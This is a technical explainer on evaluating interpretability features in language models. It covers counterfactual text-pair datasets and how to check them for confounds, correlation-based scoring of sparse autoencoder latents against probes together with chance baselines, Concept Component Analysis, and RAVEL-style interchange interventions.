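The notation $do(C=c')$ means that someone sets the concept to $c'$ rather than selecting texts that already have this value. Psychiatric nurses in this dataset are more often men than family-practice nurses are, so comparing the two groups directly would mix the effect of department with the effect of gender. Because GPT-4o writes only one text for each set of inputs, the individual effect is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x_\varepsilon)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual text. If a model gives James a 20% probability of experiencing physical violence and his counterpart 10%, the individual effect on that class is −0.1. Averaging these effects over many texts estimates the CaCE.

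LIBERTy has three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

- **Workplace violence:** nurse interviews, from which a model predicts no violence, verbal violence or physical violence (1,317 pairs)
- **Disease detection:** posts to a medical forum, from which a model predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza (932 pairs)
- **CV screening:** personal statements, from which a model judges the quality of an applicant (998 pairs)

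Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best method searched existing texts for the three that had the new concept value and were otherwise most similar to the original, as judged by a small model trained on the same prediction task. On average, it correctly ranked two changes by their effect on a class 74% of the time, compared with 49% for having a language model rewrite the text. Such rewrites had given the best explanations in an earlier study on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because CEBaB's references were themselves minimal edits, which language models can imitate well.

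Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For gender in the nurse interviews, the true effect was 1.27. A Qwen-2.5 model trained on the data scored 1.31, and GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 0.59. They conclude that some language models respond little to demographic concepts, possibly because of later safety training. But for race in the same interviews, GPT-4o scored 0.72, more than any of the other four models and more than the true effect of 0.48. GPT-4o is also an awkward test case because it wrote the texts.

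### Using such pairs on internal features

CEBaB and LIBERTy were built to test explanations of outputs. To use their pairs on an internal feature, one can replace the output $f$ with the feature's value $g$ and compute $g(\tilde{x}) - g(x_\varepsilon)$ for each pair. The labels on the other concepts and the idea of holding everything else fixed still apply, but the treatment of downstream changes does not.

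If the aim is to explain an output, James's department should change along with his gender, because the change in department is part of the total effect of gender in that world. The same change is a flaw when looking for a gender feature, because a feature for hospital departments would respond to the pair and could be mistaken for a gender feature.

There are at least two ways to avoid this problem. One is to use only concepts that do not affect any other concept in the text. These are the department in the nurse interviews, and dizziness, facial pain, weakness and fever in the forum posts. Another is to generate new pairs by changing one value in the list that GPT-4o receives and leaving the rest alone. The setup allows this because GPT-4o does not receive the causal graph.

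The same distinction matters for rewrites by a language model, which estimated total effects poorly, partly because the edits did not follow the equations. A test of an internal feature doesn't need downstream changes, so this result is not much of a reason to avoid rewrites. Toker and colleagues also compared four rewriting prompts, using the CV data and three models. Naming only the desired change gave an average ranking score of 0.49, and adding an instruction to keep all other concepts fixed raised it to 0.58. (They call a different prompt the best, but it scored 0.54 and had a larger error.) It therefore seems sensible to list in the prompt every concept that should stay the same.

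Even the generated pairs contain unintended changes. The second nurse interview omits the name James and reorders some of the questions. Only the first nurse had initially trained for a higher licence. GPT-4o was meant only to remove the mention of slight weakness from a forum post, but it also added a sentence about teaching patients to cope. When a nurse states her gender explicitly, a feature that detects the word "female" could be mistaken for a feature that represents the concept.

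Thirteen annotators rated the plausibility of pairs from LIBERTy at an average of 4.44 out of 5. They were asked whether the same person could have written the second text in a parallel world where the concept was different, so a pair can score well and still contain several unintended differences.

### Why noisy pairs need checking

Liu and colleagues added eight contrasts of their own to the 27. They name three: positive and negative ("good" and "bad"), truth and falsity ("authentic" and "fake"), and toxic and neutral ("dangerous" and "harmless"). They acknowledge that the new pairs are noisier and may not isolate one concept, but they treat the noise as a test of robustness. They report that the new directions showed the same general pattern as before.

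That is weaker support than it seems. They estimated a direction for each concept from half of its word pairs, trained a linear probe on the other half, and checked that the two directions matched. But all three named contrasts set a pleasant word against an unpleasant one, and if both halves contain the same unintended difference, both directions will reflect it. The result suggests that something consistent separates "dangerous" from "harmless", but it could be general negativity. Calling it toxicity requires further evidence, and politeness and factuality have the same problem.

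In another experiment, Liu and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels at random, and the correlation between SAE latents and the probes fell only slightly. Random mistakes like these tend to lower a score. A leak that is always on the same side of the pair is more dangerous because it can raise the score, and collecting more pairs with the same leak will not correct the error.

### A checking procedure

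The checks below go from the cheapest way of finding an unexpected difference to the final division of the data.

1. **Ask blind readers what changed.** Show them the two texts in random order, without naming the concept, and have them list every difference they notice. This works better than asking whether the intended change is present, because readers can mention things the writer never considered. Asked this way, a reader of the Shorebreak pair would probably say that the reviewer's whole opinion had changed. Readers should also flag ungrammatical sentences.

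2. **Train a classifier to guess the side from length and frequency alone.** Put the two texts of each pair in random order and record three differences between them: number of words, number of tokens and average log frequency of the words. Collect these in a vector $d$ and fit

   $$P(\text{the first text is plural}) = \sigma(v \cdot d)$$

   on some pairs, then test it on others. There is no constant term, so swapping the texts reverses the answer. If the texts match in all three respects, the classifier has nothing to go on and returns 50%. With 100 test pairs, chance alone gives an accuracy between about 40% and 60% most of the time. Anything clearly higher means that a feature could succeed without representing the concept.

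3. **Label the other concepts on both sides.** The labels should include general properties such as sentiment, formality, topic and grammaticality. Discard or repair pairs in which any of them changes. Abraham and colleagues count two texts as an edit pair only if their labels differ for one aspect alone. But their label counts cover 14,065 texts for food and only 9,541 for noise, so not every text has a label for every aspect. A missing label is not evidence that a concept stayed the same.

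4. **Hold words out between fitting and testing.** If "nurse" and "nurses" help to find a feature, no test pair should contain them. For templates, hold out some of the sentence frames too. For edited texts, follow the rule in CEBaB that an original and all its edits stay in the same part of the data. Very short lists cannot survive this step. The contrast between pronouns and possessives has four pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that its probes gave poor and unstable results on held-out words.

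The second check can also detect individual editors' habits if the classifier is given the text and has to predict who wrote it. Abraham and colleagues trained a model to identify which of the ten most active workers wrote a text, and it was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. But it did worse than random guessing on a score that weights each author equally, so it had probably learned little beyond which workers wrote the most. They concluded that any leak of the writer's identity through the text was small.

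### Repairing a flawed pair

Suppose someone wants to test grammatical number and writes this pair:

- The nurse checks her chart.
- The tired nurses check their charts.

Readers who haven't been told the intended change will notice that there is now more than one nurse and that the nurses are tired. "Tired" adds a negative tone unrelated to number, so the writer has to remove it.

The length check could have found the same mistake, because the plural sentence has six words and the singular one has five. One such pair would do little harm, but if the writer often added an adjective to the plural side, the classifier could identify that side from sentence length. Removing "tired" leaves both sentences with five words. Frequency is harder to fix, because "nurses" is rarer than "nurse" and no edit to this pair can change that. Instead, the writer can balance the whole set by using a frequency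 list to find and add nouns whose plural is the more common form, probably including "parent" and "soldier".

Labelling the other concepts uncovers two more problems. "Her" indicates a woman, while "their" leaves the gender open. The number of charts also changes, so a feature that responded only to the object of the verb would pass. Using "the chart" in both sentences solves both problems:

- The nurse checks the chart.
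- The nurses check the chart.

The verb still has to change because English requires agreement. A test can get around this by reading the feature before the model reaches the verb. Adding "near the door" after the noun makes room:

- The nurse near the door checks the chart.
- The nurses near the door check the chart.

In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "door" cannot depend on the verb, which comes later. Up to "door", the two sentences differ only in "nurse" versus "nurses". If each of those words is a single token, the sentences also have the same number of tokens up to that point.

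Using "doors" instead of "door" in both sentences of half the pairs would also improve the set. The number of the nearest noun would then vary independently of the subject's, which would expose a latent like 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M, whose value followed the noun inside the clause.

For the last check, every pair with "nurse" goes into either the data used to find the feature or the test, not both. The test should also include irregular plurals such as "men" and "children", which do not end in "s". New blind readers should then check the repaired pairs, because a repair can introduce a new difference.

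## Matching features to concepts and scoring the match

With a checked set of pairs, a researcher can record every feature's value on every text and look for the feature that follows the concept most closely. This involves no intervention, so it can support a claim that the concept is readable from the feature and, if the texts vary enough, that the feature is selective, but not that the model uses it. Scoring the match is the hardest part, because an SAE has thousands of latents and a typical contrast has about a hundred words, so some latent will nearly always match fairly well.

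### A linear probe as the reference

Nobody has a list of the true values of "plural" inside a model, so Liu and colleagues use a linear probe as a stand-in. Their score for an SAE takes six steps:

1. Run the words of a contrast, such as "album" and "albums", through the model and record the activations from the last layer.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two sides apart, and take its logit $u = w \cdot x + b$ for each word. The logit is the log-odds that the word is plural, so 0 means 50% and 3 means about 95%.
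3. Run the same activations through the SAE, record all 32,768 latents, and exponentiate their values.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between each latent and the logit.
5. Give each of the 27 concepts a different latent, choosing the assignment with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this.
6. Average the 27 correlations.

For a latent with value $z_i$ on word $i$, leaving out the exponential for now, the correlation is

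$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(z_i - \bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}}.$$

Suppose the probe's logits for "album", "albums", "dog" and "dogs" are −2, 3, −3 and 2, and a latent has the values 0, 4, 0 and 3. The correlation is 0.99, so the latent detects plurals almost as well as the probe on these four words.

The published algorithm leaves out some details needed to repeat the test. Read literally, it stacks one logit per concept, which would give one correlation per latent over 27 points. But Liu and colleagues also publish a separate score for each concept, so they presumably correlated over the words within each contrast. They also don't mention held-out words in the algorithm. This matters because an activation in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, which is usually enough for a linear probe to separate any hundred words, even if their labels are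 random.

The score also inherits the probe's mistakes, so a latent that follows word frequency will get credit if the probe has partly learned frequency.

### The theorem behind the score

Why should a latent have a linear relation to a probe's logit at all? Liu and colleagues answer with their relation $f(x) \approx A \log p(c \mid x) + b$, which needs 32 entries for only five two-valued concepts, one for each combination of values. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a preprint from the same group, replace the combinations with single concepts:

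$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_\ell$ are the concepts, and each block lists the log-probabilities, called log-posteriors, of one concept's values given the text $x$. Five two-valued concepts now need only ten entries. If "The men in the park" makes plural 99% likely, the entries for plural and singular are about −0.01 and −4.6. Every number in the activation is a weighted sum of such entries plus a constant. A linear probe can recover one concept's entries from the activation, and a good latent should do the same without labels.

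The step from combinations to single concepts relies on the text almost determining its concepts. The probability of a combination is then roughly the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In full, the theorem assumes the following:

- **Generation:** Discrete concepts produce both the context and the next token. Once the concepts are fixed, the context tells us nothing more about the next token.
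- **Training:** The model predicts the next token perfectly.
- **Diversity:** The output vectors of the tokens differ in enough directions to span the whole activation space.
- **Sufficiency:** The context leaves almost no doubt about the value of any concept.
- **Regularity:** Learning that the next token is one word and not another changes the probabilities of the concepts very little.

Diversity is a mild assumption, and the group's check on three Pythia models supports it. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. The group trained probes on the 27 contrasts and measured how uncertain the predictions were. For the two larger models, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. But a probe can be confident and wrong, and the theorem requires every concept to be nearly certain, not only 27 that are visible in single words. Even grammatical number can be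 uncertain, since "the sheep in the park" could mean one sheep or several.

Regularity is harder to accept, because the next token "are" is strong evidence about grammatical number. The proof also seems to have a gap. It discards a remainder term by citing a lemma, but the lemma as stated bounds the main term, which contains the log-posteriors. Under the regularity assumption, the lemma implies that this main term also shrinks towards zero. Unless a later version repairs this, the theorem is better treated as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

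### Concept Component Analysis

Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) is an autoencoder designed around this theorem. For an activation $f(x)$, it computes

$$\hat z = \mathcal{R}(W_e f(x) + b_e), \qquad \hat f(x) = W_d \hat z + b_d$$

and minimises $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, S(g(\hat z))$. It differs from a standard SAE in two ways. There is no ReLU, so negative values survive, and $\mathcal{R}$ only normalises the features or randomly drops some during training, to limit overfitting. The sparsity penalty $S$ also applies to a transformed value. If a feature is a log-probability, zero means that the concept is certainly present, so pushing features towards zero would switch concepts on. ConCA therefore penalises something close to $\exp(\hat z)$, the probability itself. The exact exponential made training unstable, so $g$ is a smoother function such as SoftPlus, $\log(1+e^z)$.

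One drawback is that a ConCA feature has a non-zero value on practically every token, so people can't name it by listing the few texts on which it is active, as they usually do with SAE latents.

Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and three kinds of SAE on the same 200 million tokens, with 32,768 features each, and scored them on the 27 contrasts. The top-k SAE keeps the 32 largest latents for each token, the batch-top-k SAE keeps 32 on average, and the p-annealing SAE adjusts its sparsity penalty during training. The ConCA variants differ in how they normalise. These are the mean correlations:

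| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, LayerNorm | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ConCA, GroupNorm | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ConCA, BatchNorm | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| p-annealing SAE | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Batch-top-k SAE | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

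The two best ConCA variants beat the best SAE on all five models, by 0.04 to 0.10. The BatchNorm variant does about as well as the p-annealing SAE, so removing the ReLU and moving the penalty do not produce this lead by themselves.

One reason for caution is that the same group devised the method and the test, and both rest on the same theorem. The group also chose ConCA's normalisation and activation functions by their scores on these 27 contrasts. This probably helped only a little, since most settings scored within about 0.02 of each other on Pythia-70M. The comparison also leaves out the structured SAE from the group's earlier paper, for which Liu and colleagues reported 0.77 on Pythia-2.8B. Finally, a top-k SAE has to describe each activation with 32 numbers, while ConCA can use all 32,768. This difference in sparsity probably explains much of the difference in reconstruction error (22.5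 for the SAE against 3.6 for ConCA's LayerNorm variant on Pythia-2.8B).

Results beyond the 27 contrasts are mixed. The group reports a similar ordering on 23 more contrasts of its own. On 113 classification tasks with 4 to 128 training examples each, probes on ConCA features often did better than probes on SAE latents, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA also did better in nearly all of the eight tests that used texts systematically different from the training texts, for example texts in another language.

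Another comparison in the preprint is hard to interpret. It takes the 32 features that differ most between the two sides of a pair and counts how many change rank substantially. ConCA has fewer such changes, which the researchers treat as an advantage because only one concept differs within a pair. But features that did not respond to the text at all would score best. Also, an SAE latent that goes from zero to active moves past thousands of latents that stay at zero, so the measure itself probably makes sparse features look less stable.

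### How well a random feature would do

If all 32,768 features were random numbers unrelated to the text, each feature's correlation with the logit over 100 words would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. But the test keeps only the highest correlation, which among 32,768 features is typically about four standard deviations above zero. Even these uninformative features would therefore score about 0.4.

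The chance level depends heavily on the number of words. The table gives the chance level for five of the contrasts, next to the scores Liu and colleagues published for two SAEs on Pythia-2.8B. The word counts assume that Liu and colleagues used every pair they list.

| Contrast | Words | Best of 32,768 random features | Top-k SAE | p-annealing SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he → his | 8 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
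| brief → long | 50 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| bus → seats | 100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| album → albums | 200 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Austria → Vienna | 316 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The p-annealing SAE gets its highest score on pronouns and possessives, but that contrast has only eight words, too few to support a conclusion. The scores for plurals and capitals are well above chance. The scores for things and their parts are not clearly above chance, which fits Park and colleagues' earlier finding that this was the only contrast without a consistent direction.

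Real latents can also score below the random level, as both SAEs do on brief → long. Many latents are zero on every test word and others duplicate each other, so the search has fewer than 32,768 independent chances at a high score. The null baseline therefore has to come from the actual latents rather than a formula.

Liu and colleagues do report a null baseline, but for a different quantity. They tested whether a concept's direction matches the weights of its probe, and retrained the probe with randomly permuted labels to see how much alignment arises by chance. Because this test compares one direction with one probe, its baseline doesn't measure how high the best match from a search through thousands of latents would be by chance.

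A suitable baseline is to swap the labels in a random half of each contrast's pairs and then repeat the whole procedure, retraining the probe, searching all the latents again and averaging over the concepts. A few hundred repetitions show the range of mean scores to expect when the labels are meaningless. A simpler remedy is to choose the latent on half of the pairs and score it on the other half, so that the search no longer inflates the score. On 50 held-out words, a single unrelated latent will usually score between −0.28 and 0.28.

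### Cut-offs and exponentials

The score can also be too low for a good feature. Take a latent that equals the probe's logit whenever the logit is positive and is zero otherwise, which is the best a ReLU allows. If the logits follow a standard normal distribution, the correlation is

$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)}} \approx 0.86.$$

A linear encoder could reach a score of 1. The latent still gives the right answer for every word and loses only the information about how strongly singular the singular words are.

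The loss depends on how well the probe separates the two sides. If the logits form two clusters with a standard deviation of 1, the same cut-off gives 0.95 when the clusters are centred on −3 and 3, and 0.98 when they are centred on −5 and 5. So the score can favour linear encoders such as ConCA, mostly on contrasts that the probe separates less well. A plot of the logits for each contrast shows how large this advantage could be.

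Exponentiating the features introduces another problem. It makes sense for a log-probability, whose exponential lies between 0 and 1, but an SAE latent can take any positive value. In the example with "album" and "dog", exponentiating the values 0, 4, 0 and 3 lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.89 because the largest value dominates. If the SAE's values were three times as large, the plain correlation would still be 0.99, but the exponentiated one would be 0.71. ConCA's normalisation keeps its features in a narrow range, which may protect it from this effect. The published results do not distinguish between the two explanations, but anyone with the trained features could do so by reporting the correlation with and without the exponential.

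### When one concept has several latents

The one-to-one assignment in step 5 makes the score a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a common measure in identifiability research. The assignment matters when the same feature is the best match for two concepts. Suppose feature A correlates at 0.9 with number and 0.85 with tense, while feature B correlates at 0.8 with number and 0.3 with tense. Taking the best feature for each concept would use A twice. The one-to-one assignment matches B to number and A to tense, for a mean of 0.825.

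Assigning each feature to only one concept prevents a vague feature from counting as the match for every concept, but it assumes that features and concepts correspond one to one. The verb contrasts violate this assumption. A latent that detects "-ing" forms correctly matches add → adding, adding → adds and adding → added, but the assignment counts it for only one of them.

Feature splitting is the opposite case, in which several latents divide one concept between them. The two latents in Pythia-70M for plural people and plural objects are an example. Like feature absorption, which leaves gaps in a latent's coverage, splitting reduces the share $s$ of positive cases on which the best latent is active. If half of the words are plural and the latent is otherwise perfect, with only the values on and off, its correlation with the plural label is

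$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s}{2-s}}.$$

Splitting a concept evenly between two latents lowers $s$ to 0.5 and $r$ to 0.58, even though the SAE has lost no information and the sum of the two latents would score 1. Absorption barely lowers the score. A latent that misses 5% of the cases still has an $r$ of 0.95, although those cases may matter a great deal to someone who wants to use the latent as a detector. A researcher can find the missed cases by listing the positive words on which the matched latent is zero.

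k-sparse probing relaxes the one-to-one requirement. It picks the $k$ latents that best distinguish positive from negative examples, trains a linear probe on only those, and reports its accuracy on held-out texts. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, explain that $k=1$ suits human interpretation best, while a larger $k$ allows for concepts spread over several latents. In the even split above, the best single latent classifies 75% of the words correctly and two latents classify all of them. A jump like this between $k=1$ and $k=2$ suggests splitting. If accuracy rises slowly up to $k=50$, the SAE has no compact feature for the concept, and at some point the test is only showing that a probe works.

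### What identifiability metrics miss

MCC comes from experiments with artificial data, where the true factors are known and a high score is supposed to mean that a method has recovered them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested this assumption. They built features from known factors by simple formulas, without training anything, so any wrong score had to be the metric's fault. They concentrate on three metrics:

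- **MCC** averages the correlations under the best one-to-one assignment.
- **R²** measures how much of each factor's variance a probe can explain from all the features together.
- **DCI-D** trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each feature is important for only one of them.

Each metric fails in at least one common setting. MCC can be high for features that mix concepts when those concepts are correlated. If a feature is the sum of two concepts with equal variance, its correlation with either one is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the concepts. This is 0.71 for independent concepts and 0.97 for concepts correlated at 0.9. In experiments, MCC also reached 0.97 for features that still mixed the concepts. A high MCC on texts where the concepts usually occur together is therefore no evidence that the features separate them.

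DCI-D has the opposite flaw: it gives correct features lower scores when the factors are correlated. It can also give a perfect disentanglement score when nine out of ten factors are missing, because it measures only whether the remaining features are clean. R² was less affected by correlated factors and surplus features. But it cannot distinguish one feature per concept from an arbitrary linear mixture of all the concepts, and getting one feature per concept is the main reason to train an SAE.

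Joshi and colleagues also derive a formula for the MCC of random features, which scales roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$ for $m$ features and $n$ samples. For 32,768 features and 100 words, this gives 0.46, slightly more than the 0.4 above because the formula is only approximate for finite samples. The formula can help plan a test. Lowering the chance level to 0.1 takes about 2,000 words per concept, whereas halving the number of features barely changes it.

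Some of the failures come from redundancy in the list of concepts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. A method that recovers current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage, but none of the metrics they examined distinguishes this from leaving out a factor that carries information of its own. Some of the six verb contrasts are redundant in the same way and have to be removed before computing the score.

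### Scores without a probe

CE-Bench is a benchmark for ranking whole SAEs quickly, without labels for each concept or a language model as judge. Gulko and colleagues picked 1,000 familiar subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write five pairs of contrasting stories about each. For every pair, they average each latent's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$. The independence score is the largest difference between $V_1 + V_2$ and its average over all pairs. They normalise the differences first, then add the two scores and subtract 0.25 times a measure of the SAE's sparsity.

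On 48 SAEs, the resulting score ranked 77% of pairs in the same order as the interpretability score of *SAEBench*, which uses a language model as judge. The rank correlation was 0.71. Without the sparsity term, the figures were 70% and 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise this agreement, apparently on the same SAEs, so the agreement may be lower on other SAEs.

The contrastive score shows that some latent responds to the difference between two stories, whatever that difference is, so it does not test a named concept. In the published example, one story is about an all-powerful "Apex Computer" and the other about a useless "Null Device" in a dusty corner. A latent for dust, praise or failure could produce a high score. Taking the maximum also brings back the search problem, because a maximum over more latents tends to be higher anyway. Gulko and colleagues find that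 SAEs with 65,000 latents score higher than those with 16,000 or 4,000, and suggest that wider SAEs separate concepts better. That may be true, but the scores could also be higher simply because there are more latents to choose from.

The benchmarks also rank SAE designs differently. Top-k and p-annealing SAEs scored as the most interpretable in CE-Bench, but top-k was near the bottom on the 27 contrasts. The models and layers differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but a ranking on one benchmark is weak evidence about the ranking on another. Gulko and colleagues themselves recommend using CE-Bench as a low-compute filter during development and several metrics for the final evaluation, which seems about right.

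Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare whole distributions of a feature's values. Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, this distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ measures how far $P$ departs from $M$. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A latent that is always off for singular words and on for half of the plural ones would get 0.56.

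Unlike a correlation, this distance can detect relations that aren't linear. If a feature has the same average for two concepts but varies much more for one of them, the correlation is zero but the distance is positive. On five datasets with Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE latents separated concepts better than the models' neurons did. This supports the general case for SAEs. But high separability can come from any difference between the texts, including length or frequency, so it needs the same checked pairs as a correlation.

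### Fixing the match in advance

All these scores require searching for the right latent after training. *AlignSAE* (2025) avoids the search by training chosen latents on concept labels, so the researcher knows beforehand which latent should stand for "plural". This removes the inflation from picking the best of thousands of latents. A single latent chosen in advance would have a correlation of about zero by chance, and on 100 new words any correlation above 0.2 is unlikely to be luck. Training on labels also discourages splitting a labelled concept among several latents.

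However, a latent trained on concept labels is closer to a linear probe than to a feature discovered without supervision. It can learn some other property that distinguishes the labelled texts, and a high score on similar texts will not reveal the mistake. The labels also cover only concepts that someone thought to include, so the method loses some of the appeal of unsupervised SAEs. It may well suit a researcher who wants reliable latents for a few known concepts, provided that the test texts come from a different source than the training labels.

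## Changing one concept and checking that the others stay put

The next step after scoring a match is to intervene on the feature and check that the target concept changes in the output while the other concepts stay the same. Checking only the target concept is not enough, because replacing everything the model has computed about a word would change that concept too.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark around this test, mostly using facts rather than grammar. A name like "Paris" is linked to many facts, and a separate prompt can test each one.

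### From Tokyo to Paris

A language model completes "The city of Paris is in the country of" with "France". Suppose a researcher thinks some feature of the activation at "Paris" encodes the country Paris is in. They run the model on a text about Tokyo and record the feature's value at "Tokyo". Then they rerun the Paris prompt with that value in place of the original, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If they are right, the model should now answer "Japan". They also make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

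This is an interchange intervention, the kind of swap that Solinsky and Pakhomov made with the plural latents of Pythia-70M. For a model $M$, a feature $F$, a base prompt $x$ and a source text $x'$, it is

$$\mathrm{II}(M, F, x, x') = \tau\big(M_{F \leftarrow f'}(x)\big),$$

where $f'$ is the value of $F$ when the model reads $x'$, and $\tau$ picks out the token the model predicts.

The dataset covers five types of entity:

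| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
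| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

The source text can be another question about an attribute or a Wikipedia sentence that merely mentions the entity. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and kept the entities and templates on which it was most accurate, which left 2,800 entities and an accuracy of 94–97%. The results therefore apply only to facts the model usually gets right. To check whether a feature generalises, they held out a quarter of the entities for testing in one setting and a quarter of the templates in another.

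### Cause, isolation and disentanglement

Let $E$ be the base entity (Paris), $E'$ the source entity (Tokyo) and $A$ the target attribute (country). The cause score is how often the answer becomes the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(M, F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big]$$

The isolation score uses prompts $x^*$ that ask about each of the other attributes $A^*$. It is how often the answer is still the base entity's own value:

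$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A} \setminus \{A\}|} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{II}(M, F, x^*, x') = A^*_{E}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the full set of attributes. The disentanglement score is the plain average of the two, $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$.

This average is easy to misread because interventions that don't isolate a concept can still score 0.5. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Swapping the whole activation should turn Paris into Tokyo, for a cause score of about 1 and an isolation score of about 0. Both average about 0.5, as does choosing between them at random. $\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso} - 1$ is a better scale because it is about 0 for all these interventions and 1 for a perfect feature.

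In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated an SAE with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean cause score was 0.676 and the mean disentanglement score was 0.706. If the disentanglement score weights cause and isolation equally, the isolation score is 2 × 0.706 − 0.676, or about 0.74. On the better scale, the SAE scores 0.41, which is well above the trivial interventions but less than halfway from them to a perfect result.

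An edit meant to move Paris to Japan and keep it French-speaking has to change the country and preserve the language at the same time. The two scores come from different prompts, so they don't show how often an edit does both. If they covered the same pairs of entities, an edit would do both for between 41% and 68% of the pairs.

The trivial interventions don't always score 0.5. Swapping the whole activation in Llama-2-7B averaged only 0.405 on new entities and 0.395 on new templates. The model can give an answer that is right for neither city, which lowers both scores. Huang and colleagues also swapped only the activation at the last token of the name, so later layers could still get information about the original entity from other tokens. Scores can also come out too high when the two entities share a value. If the source is Lyon, for example, the language will stay French however crude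 the swap is. Sources should therefore differ from the base in every attribute under test, and researchers should run both trivial interventions on their own test set.

Some of the combinations that the isolation score requires are also impossible. Country and continent are not causally separable by Park and colleagues' test, because no city is in both Japan and Europe. Yet after the country feature changes to Japan, the isolation score still treats "Europe" as the right continent, so a model would lose points for answering "Asia", even though that answer is consistent with Japan. Publishing isolation for each pair of attributes would let readers set such pairs aside.

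Huang and colleagues found that country and language were particularly hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five of their supervised methods had trouble with both pairs. Language and continent were easier to separate. The researchers had chosen latitude and longitude as a less correlated pair than the others they discuss, but both have numbers as answers, so correlation is probably not the only thing that makes attributes hard to separate.

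### Searching for the right subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a subspace by training on the interventions themselves. Let $h$ be the activation at "Paris", $h'$ the one at "Tokyo", and $W$ a matrix whose $k$ rows are perpendicular and of length 1. The swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h + W^\top W\,h'.$$

The first term keeps the part of Paris's activation that lies outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of Tokyo's activation that lies inside it. For example, let $h = (2, 1)$ and $h' = (0, 5)$, and let $W$ have the single row $(0.6, 0.8)$. Along this row, Paris has the value 2 and Tokyo has the value 4. The swap gives $(3.2, 2.6)$, which has Tokyo's value of 4 along the row and Paris's value of 1 in the perpendicular direction.

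$W$ starts with random rows. The algorithm performs the swap on many pairs of texts and adjusts $W$ to make the source's value more probable, while the language model's weights stay fixed. This optimises only the cause score, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also trains $W$ to keep the answers about other attributes the same.

They compared DAS and MDAS with five other methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and an SAE provides 16,384 latents as candidate features. For both, a linear classifier selects the components or latents that best predict the attribute. An adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for the subspace whose removal most hurts a classifier's predictions. Differential binary masking (DBM) uses interventions to learn which of the activation's 4,096 entries to swap, and MDBM is its multi-task version.

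| Method | Country, cause | Country, isolation | All types, new entities | All types, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | – | – | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| PCA | 0.586 | 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| SAE | 0.700 | 0.404 | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| RLAP | 0.558 | 0.382 | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| DBM | 0.706 | 0.448 | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| DAS | 0.838 | 0.301 | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| MDBM | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
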